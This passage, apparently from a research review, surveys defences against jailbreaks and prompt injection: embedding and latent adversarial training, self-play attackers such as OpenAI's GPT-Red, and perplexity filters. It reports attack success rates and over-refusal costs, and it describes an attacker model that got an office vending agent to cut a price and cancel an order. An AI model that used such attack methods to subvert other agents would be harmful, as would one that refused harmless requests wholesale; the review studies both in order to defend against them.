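Xhonneux and colleagues proposed a much cheaper inner search. A language model first turns each token into an embedding, a list of numbers. Their method, continuous adversarial training (CAT), adds a small perturbation to each embedding and leaves the text alone. Numbers can change by any amount, so the gradient shows directly how to make the attack stronger. CAT repeats

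$$\delta \leftarrow \delta + \alpha\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_\delta \log p_\theta(h\mid x+\delta)\big)$$

ten times, where $\alpha$ is the size of a step, and keeps each token's perturbation within a radius $\epsilon$. This takes 20 passes through the model: ten forward to compute the probability and ten backward to compute the gradient. R2D2's five-step update takes 2,570, and a full GCG search is nearly 13,000 times as expensive as CAT's.

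The saving over a whole training run is less certain. Xhonneux and colleagues report a factor of 299, but they assumed that R2D2 trains for 2,000 steps with 32 attacks per step, whereas HarmBench describes 500 steps with eight attacks per step. *MIXAT* (2025) estimated the computing cost for a 7-billion-parameter model at $192 for R2D2 and $20 for CAT, which suggests a factor of about ten.

CAT uses the three-term loss given above, with cut-offs to stop the safety terms from dominating. A second version, CAPO, adapts preference training and needs no data on ordinary requests. It computes how far the model has moved towards the refusal, compared with the original model $p_0$:

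$$m=\log\frac{p_\theta(r\mid x+\delta^*)}{p_0(r\mid x)}-\log\frac{p_\theta(h\mid x+\delta^*)}{p_0(h\mid x)}$$

and minimises $(m-\tfrac{1}{2\beta})^2$. DPO always gains from a wider margin between the two answers. CAPO aims for a fixed margin set by $\beta$, which discourages the model from drifting into refusing everything.

Xhonneux and colleagues tested the models on 40 HarmBench requests. The last column gives the share of their 40 harmless requests that each model answered.

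| Model | Training | GCG success | PAIR success | MT-Bench | Harmless answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | None | 70% | 27.5% | 5.76 | 100% |
| | CAT | 5% | 15% | 4.64 | 100% |
| | CAPO | 17.5% | 12.5% | 4.58 | 100% |
| Phi-3-Mini (3.8B) | None | 25% | 40% | 8.14 | 97.5% |
| | CAT | 5% | 40% | 7.39 | 65% |
| | CAPO | 0% | 0% | 7.53 | 90% |
| Mistral 7B | None | 87.5% | 90% | 6.74 | 100% |
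| | CAT | 17.5% | 77.5% | 5.81 | 100% |
| Zephyr 7B | None | 75% | 87.5% | 7.28 | 100% |
| | CAT | 5% | 10% | 5.51 | 99% |

Training on perturbed embeddings helped against GCG, even though GCG changes text. The perturbations were responsible, because the same preference training without them changed GCG's success rate by only 2.5 percentage points. Even a single attack step per update lowered the rate by 62.5 points on Gemma. Xhonneux and colleagues also found a correlation of 0.99 between a model's loss under the embedding attack and its loss under GCG, though the p-value implies that they compared only four models.

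CAT was less effective against PAIR, barely reducing its success on Mistral and not reducing it at all on Phi-3-Mini. CAT's over-refusal also looks worse on a broader test. With the chat template on, the CAT version of Zephyr refused 217 of the 5,700 exam questions, not far below R2D2's 308. An embedding attack with no limit on its size still broke every model. Anyone who has the weights can run this attack, but it isn't available to users of a hosted service because they can't submit embeddings.

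### Why would this protect against text?

Perturbed embeddings rarely correspond to real tokens, so it isn't obvious why training on them should protect a model against prompts that someone can type. Fu and Wang (2026) give the first theoretical explanation in *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, but they derive it for a far simpler model and task.

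The model is a linear transformer, a simplified network that combines information from different input positions without the usual nonlinear steps. Its prompt contains $N$ example points with numerical labels, and it must predict the label of a new point. The attacker can move the last $M$ example points by up to $\rho$ each, which stands in for an adversarial suffix. Training perturbs the points' embeddings instead, by at most $\epsilon$.

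Fu and Wang replace the training loss with an upper bound that they can minimise exactly. They prove that the resulting model's error under attack is at most

$$\mathcal{O}\!\left(\frac{(1+M\rho^2/N^2)\,\sum_i \sigma_i^4}{\sigma_{\min}^4+\epsilon^4}\right)+\mathcal{O}(1)$$

where the singular values $\sigma_i$ measure how much the embedding matrix stretches inputs in different directions, and $\sigma_{\min}$ is the smallest. A larger $\epsilon$ reduces the first term, so training against bigger embedding perturbations gives a better guarantee against changes to the original input. In their solution, $\epsilon^2$ works much like the penalty in ridge regression, which makes a prediction less sensitive to its data. The model reacts less to the example points, including the ones the attacker has moved. It presumably reacts less to legitimate information too, which would fit the loss of usefulness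 in practice.

This mechanism is plausible, but it is far from a guarantee for real language models. The second term does not shrink as $\epsilon$ grows, and a smaller upper bound on the error does not prove that the error falls. Predicting a number is also very different from recognising a harmful request.

The bound is smaller when the singular values are neither very large nor very small, so Fu and Wang added a penalty on their variance to CAT and called the result ER-CAT. They tested both methods on six models of 2 to 8 billion parameters. On Vicuna 7B, GCG succeeded on 84.6% of attempts before training, 12.6% after CAT and 16.4% after ER-CAT. The model's win rate against a reference model on ordinary instructions fell from 76.9% to 36.7% with CAT, but only to 65.1% with ER-CAT. On Llama-3.1-8B, CAT had the higher win rate, at 45.7% compared with 29.7% for ER-CAT.

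These results do little to confirm the theory. Fu and Wang gave the safety loss a weight of 0.5 in CAT and 0.1 in ER-CAT. That difference alone could explain why ER-CAT sometimes preserved more usefulness. Changing the strength of the new penalty made little difference. Their figures for plain CAT are still a useful warning, because it lowered Mistral 7B's win rate from 91.0% to 15.8%, a much larger loss than MT-Bench had suggested.

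### Hidden layers and rewritten requests

*Latent adversarial training* (LAT) moves the perturbation deeper into the model. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (2024) describes the model as a composition $g(f(x))$, where $f$ turns text into activations and $g$ turns the activations into probabilities for the reply. The attack looks for a perturbation $\delta$ of limited size that makes the harmful answer likely under $g(f(x)+\delta)$, and training teaches the model to behave well despite it. In principle, such a perturbation can directly suppress the activations associated with refusal, as Arditi and colleagues saw an optimised suffix do.

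Neither CAT nor LAT needs to produce a realistic rewording of a request. MixAT adds one. It first has a language model rewrite the harmful request using one of 40 persuasion strategies, and then perturbs the embeddings of the rewritten text. If $R(x)$ is the set of rewritten requests, the attack can reach

$$\{\,x'+\delta \;:\; x'\in R(x),\ \lVert\delta\rVert_2\le\epsilon\,\}$$

For half of the training batches it perturbs the original request instead, because a model trained only on rewritten requests can become worse at refusing plain ones.

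*MIXAT* compared the methods on 40 HarmBench requests using seven kinds of test, including direct requests, human-written jailbreaks, GCG and PAIR. In the table, "any attack" is the share of requests for which at least one of the seven succeeded. XSTest is a set of 250 harmless requests designed to detect over-refusal.

| Model | Training | GCG | PAIR | Any attack | XSTest answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
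| Zephyr 7B | None | 85% | 97.5% | 100% | 98.8% |
| | R2D2 | 0% | 7.5% | 77.5% | 33.6% |
| | CAT | 5% | 42.5% | 70% | 50.8% |
| | LAT | 45% | 85% | 97.5% | 93.2% |
| | MixAT | 12.5% | 0% | 15% | 74.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | None | 47.5% | 67.5% | 90% | 98.0% |
| | CAT | 7.5% | 70% | 82.5% | 48.4% |
| | LAT | 0% | 20% | 40% | 63.6% |
| | MixAT | 22.5% | 2.5% | 25% | 40.0% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | None | 70% | 97.5% | 100% | 98.8% |
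| | CAT | 12.5% | 65% | 82.5% | 42.0% |
| | MixAT | 7.5% | 2.5% | 7.5% | 47.2% |

Models trained with R2D2 or CAT did well in the GCG column, but on every one of them, at least one of the seven tests succeeded for 70% or more of the requests. MixAT did much better overall, though GCG remained its main weakness. Basing a tenth of the training samples on GCG reduced GCG's success rate on Llama 3 from 22.5% to 2.5%, but raised the estimated training cost from about $8 to $64.

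Two further experiments help explain the gain. When the researchers prepared all the attacks in advance on the original model, the any-attack rate rose from 12.5% to 25% on Zephyr and from 25% to 52.5% on Llama 3. This is good evidence for regenerating attacks as the model changes. Training on rewritten requests and perturbations in separate examples also worked less well, with any-attack rates of 22.5% and 37.5%.

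MixAT still made Llama 3 much less useful. After training, the model refused 60% of the harmless XSTest requests, up from 2%, which would be hard to accept in a general-purpose assistant.

Individual figures in the table need some caution. PAIR succeeded on 7.5% of requests against R2D2 in this table, but on 60% in Xhonneux and colleagues' table for the same released model. Testing on only 40 requests makes results noisy, but a gap that large probably comes from differences in how the two groups ran PAIR. The LAT result for Llama 3 is also uncertain. The any-attack rate was 40% for the released model, but 67.5% when the researchers retrained LAT with its public code.

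### Two ways to miss an attack

Hu and colleagues argue that earlier methods put too much effort into the inner search and too little into the choice of prompts. Ideally, training would minimise the population robust risk,

$$R_{\text{pop}}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim q}\big[\ell_{\text{rob}}(x,y;\theta)\big]$$

where $q$ is the true distribution of prompts and answers, and $\ell_{\text{rob}}$ is the worst loss an attacker can cause near a given prompt. In practice, training falls short because the dataset covers natural prompts poorly, as with past-tense rewording, or because the local search fails to find the worst perturbation.

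Their method, Distributional Adversarial Training (DAT), generates the missing prompts with a diffusion language model. Such a model can fill in any missing part of a text rather than only continuing it, so it can start from a harmful answer and propose prompts that might have led to it. For each type of harmful request in HarmBench's training set, Hu and colleagues generated 1,000 prompts, kept the 16 that worked best against the target model, and ran CAT on them.

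Llama 3 8B was tested on 100 harmful requests. The attacks included diffusion-generated prompts and "best-of-N", which sends many randomly altered copies of a request.

| Training | GCG | PAIR | Best-of-N | Diffusion | Any attack | XSTest answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39% | 30% | 99% | 98% | 100% | 66.0% |
| CAT | 4% | 13% | 0% | 88% | 88% | 46.4% |
| MixAT with GCG | 4% | 3% | 2% | 77% | 77% | 45.6% |
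| Diffusion prompts without CAT | 20% | 13% | 88% | 23% | 88% | 53.6% |
| DAT | 8% | 8% | 0% | 32% | 36% | 46.4% |

CAT stopped best-of-N but not the diffusion prompts, while training on diffusion prompts alone stopped those prompts but not best-of-N. DAT resisted both, which supports the idea that coverage and local search are separate problems. On Qwen2.5 14B, DAT reduced the any-attack rate to 18%, compared with 75% for MixAT, but the share of XSTest requests answered fell from 74.8% to 46.4%.

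Increasing the number of training prompts per type of request from one to 16 cut the diffusion attack's success rate on Llama 3 from 54% to 22%. But training on the 16 least effective prompts gave less protection than training on a single effective one.

However, DAT's advantage depends heavily on its results against the diffusion attack, which generates test prompts by the same method DAT uses for training and so clearly favours DAT. Against GCG and PAIR on Llama 3, DAT did slightly worse than MixAT. The main comparison also leaves out past-tense and translated requests, the failures that motivated the method, so it is still unclear how well DAT covers natural prompts in general.

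Hu and colleagues also prove a bound on the difference between the ideal risk and the risk under diffusion-generated prompts:

$$\big|R_{\text{pop}}(\theta)-R_{\text{diff}}(\theta)\big|\;\le\;2M\eta$$

Here $M$ is the largest absolute value the loss can take. The bound assumes that the total variation distance between the real prompts behind a harmful answer and the diffusion model's prompts is at most $\eta$, averaged over harmful answers. Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event, so it runs from 0 to 1. If $M$ were 10 and $\eta$ were 0.05, the two risks could differ by at most 1.

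Nobody knows the real distribution of prompts, so nobody can measure $\eta$. A loss made of log-probabilities has no natural maximum, and keeping only the 16 most effective prompts changes the distribution that the theorem describes. The bound explains why a more realistic prompt generator should help, but it doesn't guarantee that the trained model is safe, and a small gap between the two risks doesn't mean that either is low.

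### More weight on hard examples

The methods so far average the loss over all the attacks in a batch, so a few successful ones can disappear among many failures. Zhang, Birrell and colleagues (2026), in *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models*, keep the existing attacks and change the averaging. Their method, WARDEN, prepares for the worst reweighting of the training examples within a set distance $\rho$ of equal weights. If $L_i$ is the loss on example $i$ of $n$, it minimises

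$$\min_{\lambda\ge 0}\left\{\lambda\rho+(\lambda+\kappa)\log\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\exp\!\left(\frac{L_i}{\lambda+\kappa}\right)\right\}$$

where $\kappa$ is a small constant that keeps the calculation stable. The effect is to weight each example in proportion to $\exp(L_i/(\lambda+\kappa))$. With two examples whose losses are 1 and 3, the harder one gets 55% of the weight if $\lambda+\kappa$ is 10, and 88% if it is 1. WARDEN either learns $\lambda$ along with the model or recalculates it at every step.

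The researchers added WARDEN to CAT, CAPO and MixAT on four models, each with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The table shows average attack success across direct requests, human-written jailbreaks, GCG, and AutoDAN, which automatically searches for whole prompts. Its last column uses Xhonneux and colleagues' 40 harmless requests.

| Model and base method | Treatment of $\lambda$ | Average attack success, before → after WARDEN | Harmless answered, before → after |
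|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, CAPO | Recalculated | 44.1% → 20.6% | 97.5% → 95% |
| Zephyr 7B, CAPO | Recalculated | 22.6% → 12.1% | 97.5% → 47.5% |
| Llama 3 8B, CAT | Learned | 6.3% → 0% | 100% → 65% |
| Llama 3 8B, CAT | Recalculated | 6.3% → 4.5% | 100% → 100% |
| Llama 3 8B, MixAT | Learned | 3.1% → 1.3% | 90% → 100% |

Reweighting helped most where the base method had left many successful attacks, though on Zephyr it came with severe over-refusal. It also needs careful tuning. On Mistral with CAPO, keeping $\lambda$ fixed at 5 gave an average attack success rate of 53.6%, worse than plain CAPO. Zhang, Birrell and colleagues acknowledge that emphasising hard examples doesn't guarantee protection against very different attacks. They did not test PAIR, the attack CAT had defended against least well.

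Xhonneux and colleagues reported that CAT reduced GCG's success rate on Llama 2 7B from 42.5% to 5%. Zhang, Birrell and colleagues found a much smaller reduction, from 32.5% to 30%, when they tested a publicly released CAT version as a baseline.

### Larger models and informed attackers

None of these papers tests a frontier model. The largest model in the comparisons is Qwen2.5 32B, and Xhonneux and colleagues say they lacked the computing power to try models of 70 billion parameters or more. Cost may not be the main obstacle for a large developer, since *MIXAT* trained the 32-billion-parameter model for about $53 and found that cost grows roughly in proportion to model size. It is harder to predict how much usefulness a much more capable model would lose from this training. Size alone is unlikely to make a model resistant, because Mazeika and colleagues found no relationship between size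 and resistance within families of models from 7 to 70 billion parameters.

There is also little evidence about attackers who know how a model was trained. Xhonneux and colleagues tested the attack of Andriushchenko and colleagues. It succeeded on every request against the original Phi-3-Mini and on none after CAT or CAPO. They call the attack adaptive, but they used it as published instead of adapting it to their defence. An informed attacker could choose an objective that the training had not covered. For example, R2D2 kept GCG from reaching a low loss on its usual target, but this is little evidence that it would do so for other targets.

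Sampling ten replies at higher randomness from Llama 3 trained with MixAT made at least one harmful reply more likely, even though the average success rate hardly changed. New attacks can also succeed against defences they weren't designed to target. Hu and colleagues' diffusion prompts, which use a method published in late 2025, succeeded on 88% of requests against CAT and 94% against LAT.

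## Does training against a learned attacker work better?

MixAT and DAT did better than earlier methods by adding prompts that read like natural language, but a fixed procedure produced those prompts. In self-play safety training, a language model produces them instead, learning to attack while the model being protected learns to resist. On small open models, this seems to protect better against PAIR than training on attacks found using gradients. OpenAI has used it on a far larger scale, with very large gains against prompt injection. The evidence on jailbreaks is more limited, and for GPT-5.6 it shows little change.

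### How the two models train each other

In each round, the attacker receives a goal and writes a prompt, the defender responds, and a program or a judge model scores the response. The attacker earns a reward for a valid failure, in which the defender breaks its rules and the attacker keeps to its own. Without restrictions, the attacker could write the harmful content itself and ask the defender to translate it. The defender earns a reward for resisting while still completing its ordinary task, because if it only had to resist, it could refuse everything.

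Reinforcement learning then updates both models. The aim resembles the min-max objective of ordinary adversarial training, but what the attacker learns on one request now helps it with the next. One common update rule, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), has a model write several responses to the same prompt. If response $i$ earns reward $r_i$, its advantage is

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

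where $G$ is the number of responses, and those with a positive advantage become more likely. If one attack in four succeeds with reward 1 and the others earn 0, the successful one has an advantage of about 1.7 and the rest about −0.6. If all four fail, none is better than average and the attacker learns nothing from that request. A defender that resists every time learns nothing either, so each model needs an opponent of roughly its own strength.

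A fixed attacker becomes less useful during training because the defender learns to stop its particular attacks and then learns little more from it, even though other attacks would still work. OpenAI tested this by training a smaller GPT-5-series model against three kinds of attacker: a frozen model, a frozen model that could query the defender and revise its attack, and a model that learned through self-play. The defender trained against the self-play attacker improved fastest and ended with the best resistance on held-out tests of direct prompt injection. The self-play attacker's success rate rose when it found a new strategy and dipped when the defender learned to resist that strategy.

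An attacker trained against only one defender has little incentive to try other styles of attack once one works. In OpenAI's early runs with a single defender, attackers often settled on a narrow set of strategies. Attackers trained against a defender that was not updated also did worse against models they had not been trained against. Using several defenders with different strengths pushes the attacker to look for each one's weakness. After OpenAI trained an attacker against nine frozen models, the attacks it had found for one model did not always work on the other eight.

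### GPT-Red

OpenAI announced GPT-Red, its main self-play attacker, in July 2026. It started from the weights of GPT-5.5, then the company's best model, and trained against GPT-5.5 and a range of earlier models. The run used about as much computing power as the reinforcement learning stage of a recent GPT-5 model. OpenAI calls it the largest documented safety training run.

A typical round begins with an ordinary task, such as searching the web, reading email or editing code. The training system chooses a defender, a harmful goal and one place where an outsider could plausibly insert text, such as a search result or a downloaded file. GPT-Red can then send trial attacks to the defender. It sometimes sees the defender's full response, and often the token probabilities too, which is more than many outside attackers would get. When GPT-Red submits its final attack, the system checks whether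 it is valid. GPT-Red gets no reward for an invalid attack. If the attack is valid, the system inserts it and lets the defender continue the task.

An attacker does much better when it can learn from trial attacks. In an experiment with a frozen attacker, OpenAI found that refining an attack over successive queries worked better than making the same number of independent attempts, especially when the attacker had many queries. GPT-Red also learned to use its queries better than GPT-5.5 did. Against GPT-5.1, it succeeded in 84% of the scenarios from a 2025 prompt-injection competition, while OpenAI's figure for human red-teamers was 13%. OpenAI acknowledges that people may still find kinds of attack that GPT-Red would not try.

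Attacks that GPT-Red develops on a simulated copy can also work on the live system. After practising on a simulation, it got an AI agent that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50 and cancel another customer's order.

OpenAI then used GPT-Red to write prompt injections for GPT-5.6's own reinforcement learning. GPT-Red had already finished training, so GPT-5.6 learned from a very strong attacker that was no longer improving. The controlled experiments are better evidence for live self-play, while GPT-5.6 mainly shows how useful the resulting attacks are. Weaker versions of GPT-Red had already supplied attacks for several earlier releases.

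### GPT-5.6 and prompt injection

OpenAI tested GPT-5.6 on attacks held out from its training. It ranked GPT-Red's attacks by how often they worked against a defender model, then trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half and tested it on the stronger half. It also held out one dataset from each area of use, such as web search, and the whole area of agentic coding, where a model works with files and software tools. GPT-5.6 eventually resisted more than half of the attacks in each of these tests, and 89% in the best case. These are good results for deliberately difficult tests, but many attacks still succeeded.

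GPT-5.6 also resisted all the human-written attacks from the 2025 competition; the one apparent success was a grading error. But people had written those attacks for other models, and OpenAI only replayed them. Nasr and colleagues' tests of twelve defences showed that a low success rate for old attacks can mean little once someone adapts them.

The main automated test uses an attacker, GPT-Red, that adjusts to its target. GPT-Red attacked each model in the competition's scenarios, and its success rate fell with successive releases. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*, 3.77% of attempts succeeded against Sol, the flagship version of GPT-5.6, and 3.32% and 2.94% against the smaller Terra and Luna. Direct prompt injections, in which the user tries to override the developer's instructions, succeeded against Sol about 0.05% of the time.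 Resistance to one class of direct injection, which an early version of GPT-Red had discovered, rose from 5.2% for GPT-5.1 to 95.9% for GPT-5.6.

This test is limited because GPT-Red's attacks had also helped to train GPT-5.6. Although the competition scenarios were new to the model, it had already seen this attacker's style, so an equally capable attacker with a different style might do considerably better. An older test in OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), which uses known attacks on search and other tools, is somewhat reassuring. GPT-5.1 resisted 42.3% of those attacks, GPT-5.4 69.7% and GPT-5.6 Sol 91.0%.

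OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which covers the next major model, reports that resistance to GPT-Red's indirect injections rose from 96.23% to 99.79%, so failures became about 18 times rarer. The improvement was smaller when the security company Gray Swan tested Astra on 1,810 attacks from its own competitions. The estimated chance that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed was 8.5%, compared with 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol, about a threefold improvement. The first ratio is based on single attempts and the second on sets of 15, so they are not strictly comparable. Still, the difference suggests that tests with GPT-Red may overstate progress against other attackers.

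Over-refusal is harder to assess because OpenAI published no figures for it. OpenAI says it tested for over-refusal, and that GPT-5.6's gains did not come from refusing legitimate requests or from lost capability. The claim is believable because training rewarded the model for finishing the original task, and a model that ignored everything it retrieved would often fail. But R2D2's benchmark score hid severe over-refusal, so figures for GPT-5.6 would be useful.

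### Refusal jailbreaks

GPT-Red was trained on jailbreaks as well as injections, though OpenAI says it has had less training on jailbreaks. Its task was to steer ordinary conversations towards prohibited help, over one turn or several, while a judge scored how close the defender's answer came to the most harmful one possible. The defender's task was to lower that score by refusing or giving a safe answer.

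OpenAI tested GPT-5.6 with attackers that probe the model and change course over a conversation, and found that Sol performed about as well as GPT-5.5. The test leaves out the deployed product's classifiers and other safeguards, so it measures the model's own resistance. It is also strict, because the model fails if any attempt within the attacker's budget succeeds. OpenAI treats the results as provisional because it is still changing the test.

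Jailbreaks are probably harder to train against than injections because the right response is less clear. With an injection, a program can often check whether the defender ignored the inserted instruction. In a jailbreak, the harmful request is the task, and a judge has to decide how much help is too much. When the judge is wrong, training rewards harmful answers or withholds reward from harmless ones.

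GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, does show an improvement. The OpenAI card describes a fixed set of jailbreaks about biology, violence and cybersecurity, written by attacker models such as GPT-Red. Half came from an attacker that had supplied no training data. Astra refused a high proportion of them, but the comparison with older models is biased in its favour because the attackers wrote the prompts to break those models. In a separate announcement, OpenAI says Astra refuses 91.5% of requests in its cybersecurity jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

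Astra's result against live, multi-turn attackers is more convincing because it did better than earlier models even though these attackers were quite different from those it trained against. OpenAI also reports that Astra refuses fewer harmless requests than GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 while handling harmful ones more safely. However, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) credits the jailbreak gains to "new robustness safety training techniques" without explaining them, so outsiders can't tell how much self-play contributed.

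The same difficulty applies to other developers. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), from the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence, tested four families of automated jailbreak on Anthropic's Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, using 7,826 harmful requests. It counted an attack as successful only if at least four of five judge models agreed, and found that all three models resisted most of the attacks. This is useful evidence of the models' resistance, but it doesn't show which part of their training is responsible.

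### Self-play on open models

Academic work gives a clearer view of jailbreaks, though on much smaller models. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) presents Self-RedTeam, a method that trains one model to alternate between attacking and defending. In *MAGIC*, Wen, He and colleagues (2026) object that this pulls the same weights in opposite directions, and they train two separate models instead.

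Their attacker needs some preparation, because an ordinary chat model usually refuses to write attacks. They first fine-tune it on examples of 20 rewriting strategies, with reasoning supplied by Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The two models then take turns learning, with one frozen while the other improves, on 15,000 harmful and 15,000 harmless requests. The rewards are

$$R_D=R_{\text{harm}}+R_{\text{ref}},\qquad R_A=-R_D+R_{\text{format}}$$

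for the defender and attacker respectively. $R_{\text{harm}}$ is positive for a safe answer and negative for an unsafe one. $R_{\text{ref}}$ is positive when the defender refuses a harmful request or answers a harmless one, and negative when it does the reverse. $R_{\text{format}}$ only makes the attacker keep its reasoning separate from its prompt. Since the attacker gains whatever the defender loses, it also profits from rewording a harmless request so that the defender wrongly refuses it.

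Wen and colleagues prove that the defender is safe at a subgame perfect equilibrium, where it gives its best possible reply to every prompt the attacker could write. They define an unsafe reply as one with a negative reward, and assume that every prompt has a reply with a reward of at least zero. The best reply therefore has a reward of at least zero, so it is safe. The proof is correct but offers little assurance in practice, because the defender is trained only on the prompts its opponent happens to write, and the difficulty is getting it to reply well to all the others.

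On WildGuardTest, a fixed set of adversarial prompts, Qwen2.5-7B gave harmful answers to 36.5% of prompts before training against a learned attacker, 25.5% after Self-RedTeam and 2.3% after MAGIC. For Llama 3.1 8B, the figures were 18.7%, 9.4% and 1.2%. The comparison is somewhat biased towards MAGIC, because the model that judged the answers also supplied the rewards in MAGIC's training. The Self-RedTeam figures also come from the paper on MAGIC, a rival method, although Wen and colleagues used Liu and colleagues' released models for Qwen and their published results for Llama.

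Wen and colleagues also ran searches against Qwen2.5-7B, with GPT-4o as the judge. TAP is a version of PAIR that explores several lines of attack at once, and AutoDAN-Turbo collects strategies as it runs.

| Attack | No extra training | Self-RedTeam | MAGIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 43.9% | 22.5% | 11.3% |
| PAIR | 44.4% | 31.9% | 25.3% |
| TAP | 63.8% | 40.0% | 35.6% |
| AutoDAN | 47.8% | 30.3% | 24.4% |
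| AutoDAN-Turbo | 75.0% | 66.9% | 54.7% |

MAGIC did best in every row, but attacks still succeeded against it far more often than the 2.3% from the fixed prompts. In a multi-turn test that counted a request as broken if any of ten strategies worked, the attack success rate fell only from 94.9% to 85.4%. The larger Qwen2.5-14B also became somewhat less useful, as its win rate against a reference model on ordinary instructions fell from 38.1% to 31.0%.

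In another experiment, Wen and colleagues froze MAGIC's attacker or removed it, again with Qwen2.5-7B. The results, shown in the table, complicate the case against fixed attackers.

| Training | Attack success on adversarial prompts | Harmless requests in jailbreak style answered | Plain harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 70.1% | 99.2% | 94.0% |
| No attacker, plain requests only | 12.7% | 49.6% | 99.6% |
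| Frozen attacker | 12.7% | 91.6% | 81.2% |
| Full MAGIC | 19.8% | 96.8% | 94.5% |

More attacks succeeded against the defender trained against the learning attacker than against the one trained against the frozen attacker. But it also refused far fewer harmless requests, perhaps because the learning attacker kept searching for mistaken refusals as well as harmful answers. A comparison based only on attack success would have favoured training with the frozen attacker, or even with no attacker.

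### Should one model play both roles?

*Be Your Own Red Teamer* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) again uses one model as both attacker and defender. In its method, Safety Self-Play (SSP), a judge scores each reply from 1 (a refusal or safe redirection) to 5 (full compliance). For a score of $S$, the attacker earns $(S-1)/4$ and the defender earns $(5-S)/4$, so the two rewards always add up to 1.

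SSP also saves its failures, keeping both the attacks that beat the defender and the goals on which the attacker failed. It chooses which to practise again by the priority

$$(1-\bar r_i)+c\sqrt{\frac{\ln N}{n_i+1}}$$

where $\bar r_i$ is the latest reward on item $i$, $n_i$ is how often the model has practised it, $N$ is the number of saved items and $c$ is a constant. The first term favours items on which the model still does badly, and the second favours items it has rarely revisited. An item leaves the collection once its reward is high enough. This addresses a risk in all self-play, that a defender forgets old attacks while it learns to resist new ones.

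Wang and colleagues trained four models of 7 or 8 billion parameters on 5,000 harmful goals. They compared SSP with two gradient-based methods, R2D2 and CAT, and with ACE-Safety, which, like SSP, develops attack and defence together.

| Model | Attack | No defence | R2D2 | CAT | ACE-Safety | SSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | GCG | 85.2% | 32.4% | 26.2% | 2.5% | 1.7% |
| | PAIR | 80.4% | 38.6% | 31.4% | 3.1% | 2.4% |
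| Vicuna 7B | GCG | 91.2% | 35.5% | 24.3% | 8.5% | 8.8% |
| | PAIR | 85.3% | 41.6% | 32.8% | 9.8% | 6.7% |
| Llama 3 8B | GCG | 78.4% | 14.4% | 13.1% | 4.5% | 1.5% |
| | PAIR | 68.2% | 12.6% | 13.7% | 3.8% | 2.2% |
| Mistral 8B | GCG | 84.3% | 28.6% | 22.5% | 8.1% | 8.5% |
| | PAIR | 75.7% | 33.4% | 28.1% | 9.1% | 6.5% |

This is the most direct evidence that training against learned attackers works better than training against gradient-based ones. SSP and ACE-Safety beat both older methods on every model, even against GCG, the attack R2D2 trains on. The size of the advantage is less certain. PAIR succeeded on 13.7% of requests against CAT on Llama 3 8B here, but on 70% in *MIXAT*. Wang and colleagues also report both 5.1% (in the main comparison) and 10.1% (in a later one) for the same test of SSP on Vicuna, using Andriushchenko and colleagues' attack.

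Nothing in SSP's reward encourages the model to answer harmless requests. Models trained with SSP refused 24% to 25% of the harmless requests in OR-Bench, a test of over-refusal, while models with the other defences in that comparison refused 28% to 36%. Without a figure for the original models, we can't tell how much of this refusal SSP caused. SSP did reduce some abilities, with Llama 3 8B's score on a set of school mathematics problems falling from 84.5% to 75.3% and Qwen2.5-7B's score on a broad exam falling from 79.5% to 72.6%.

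The two groups disagree about whether the roles should share weights. Wen and colleagues blame sharing for Self-RedTeam's weaker results, whereas Wang and colleagues found that SSP did worse without a shared model, with PAIR's success on Qwen2.5-7B rising from 2.4% to 6.9%. Comparing MAGIC with SSP doesn't resolve the disagreement, because the groups must have tested PAIR under very different conditions. It succeeded on 44.4% of requests against the original Qwen2.5-7B in one paper and 80.4% in the other.

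Training one model as both attacker and defender also has a drawback that defence scores don't measure, because the finished model is a capable attacker. SSP's prompts succeeded on 59.0% of requests against GPT-4o and 31.5% against Claude 3.5. OpenAI keeps GPT-Red separate from the models it deploys so that the attacker's malicious abilities stay out of reach. A developer who published the weights of a model trained in both roles would also be releasing an attacker.

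## Can the attack be caught in the prompt or in the model's activations?

Adversarial training and self-play change how a model responds to an attack. A developer can also try to detect the attack, either in the text of the prompt or in the model's activations as it processes the prompt. Text checks stop almost all standard GCG suffixes but are much less effective against attacks written in normal language. Activation detectors cover more kinds of attack, but one with a reported attack success rate of 0% failed badly once other researchers redesigned the attack. Developers have so far tested newer detectors only against attacks they designed themselves.

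### Perplexity filters

GCG chooses tokens purely for their effect on the loss, so its suffixes usually look like gibberish. Perplexity measures how improbable a text is according to a language model. For a prompt $x$ of $t$ tokens, it is

$$\mathrm{PPL}(x)=\exp\!\left(-\frac{1}{t}\sum_{i=1}^{t}\log p(x_i\mid x_{<i})\right)$$

If every token has a probability of 1/20, the perplexity is 20. A perplexity filter rejects any prompt that scores above a chosen threshold.

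Because perplexity averages over tokens, ordinary text can mask a suffix. Suppose an ordinary token has a probability of 1/20 and a suffix token 1/10,000. Twenty of each give a perplexity of 447, but 180 ordinary tokens and 20 suffix tokens give only 37. A windowed filter avoids this by scoring short stretches separately, so a ten-token window inside the suffix would still score 10,000.

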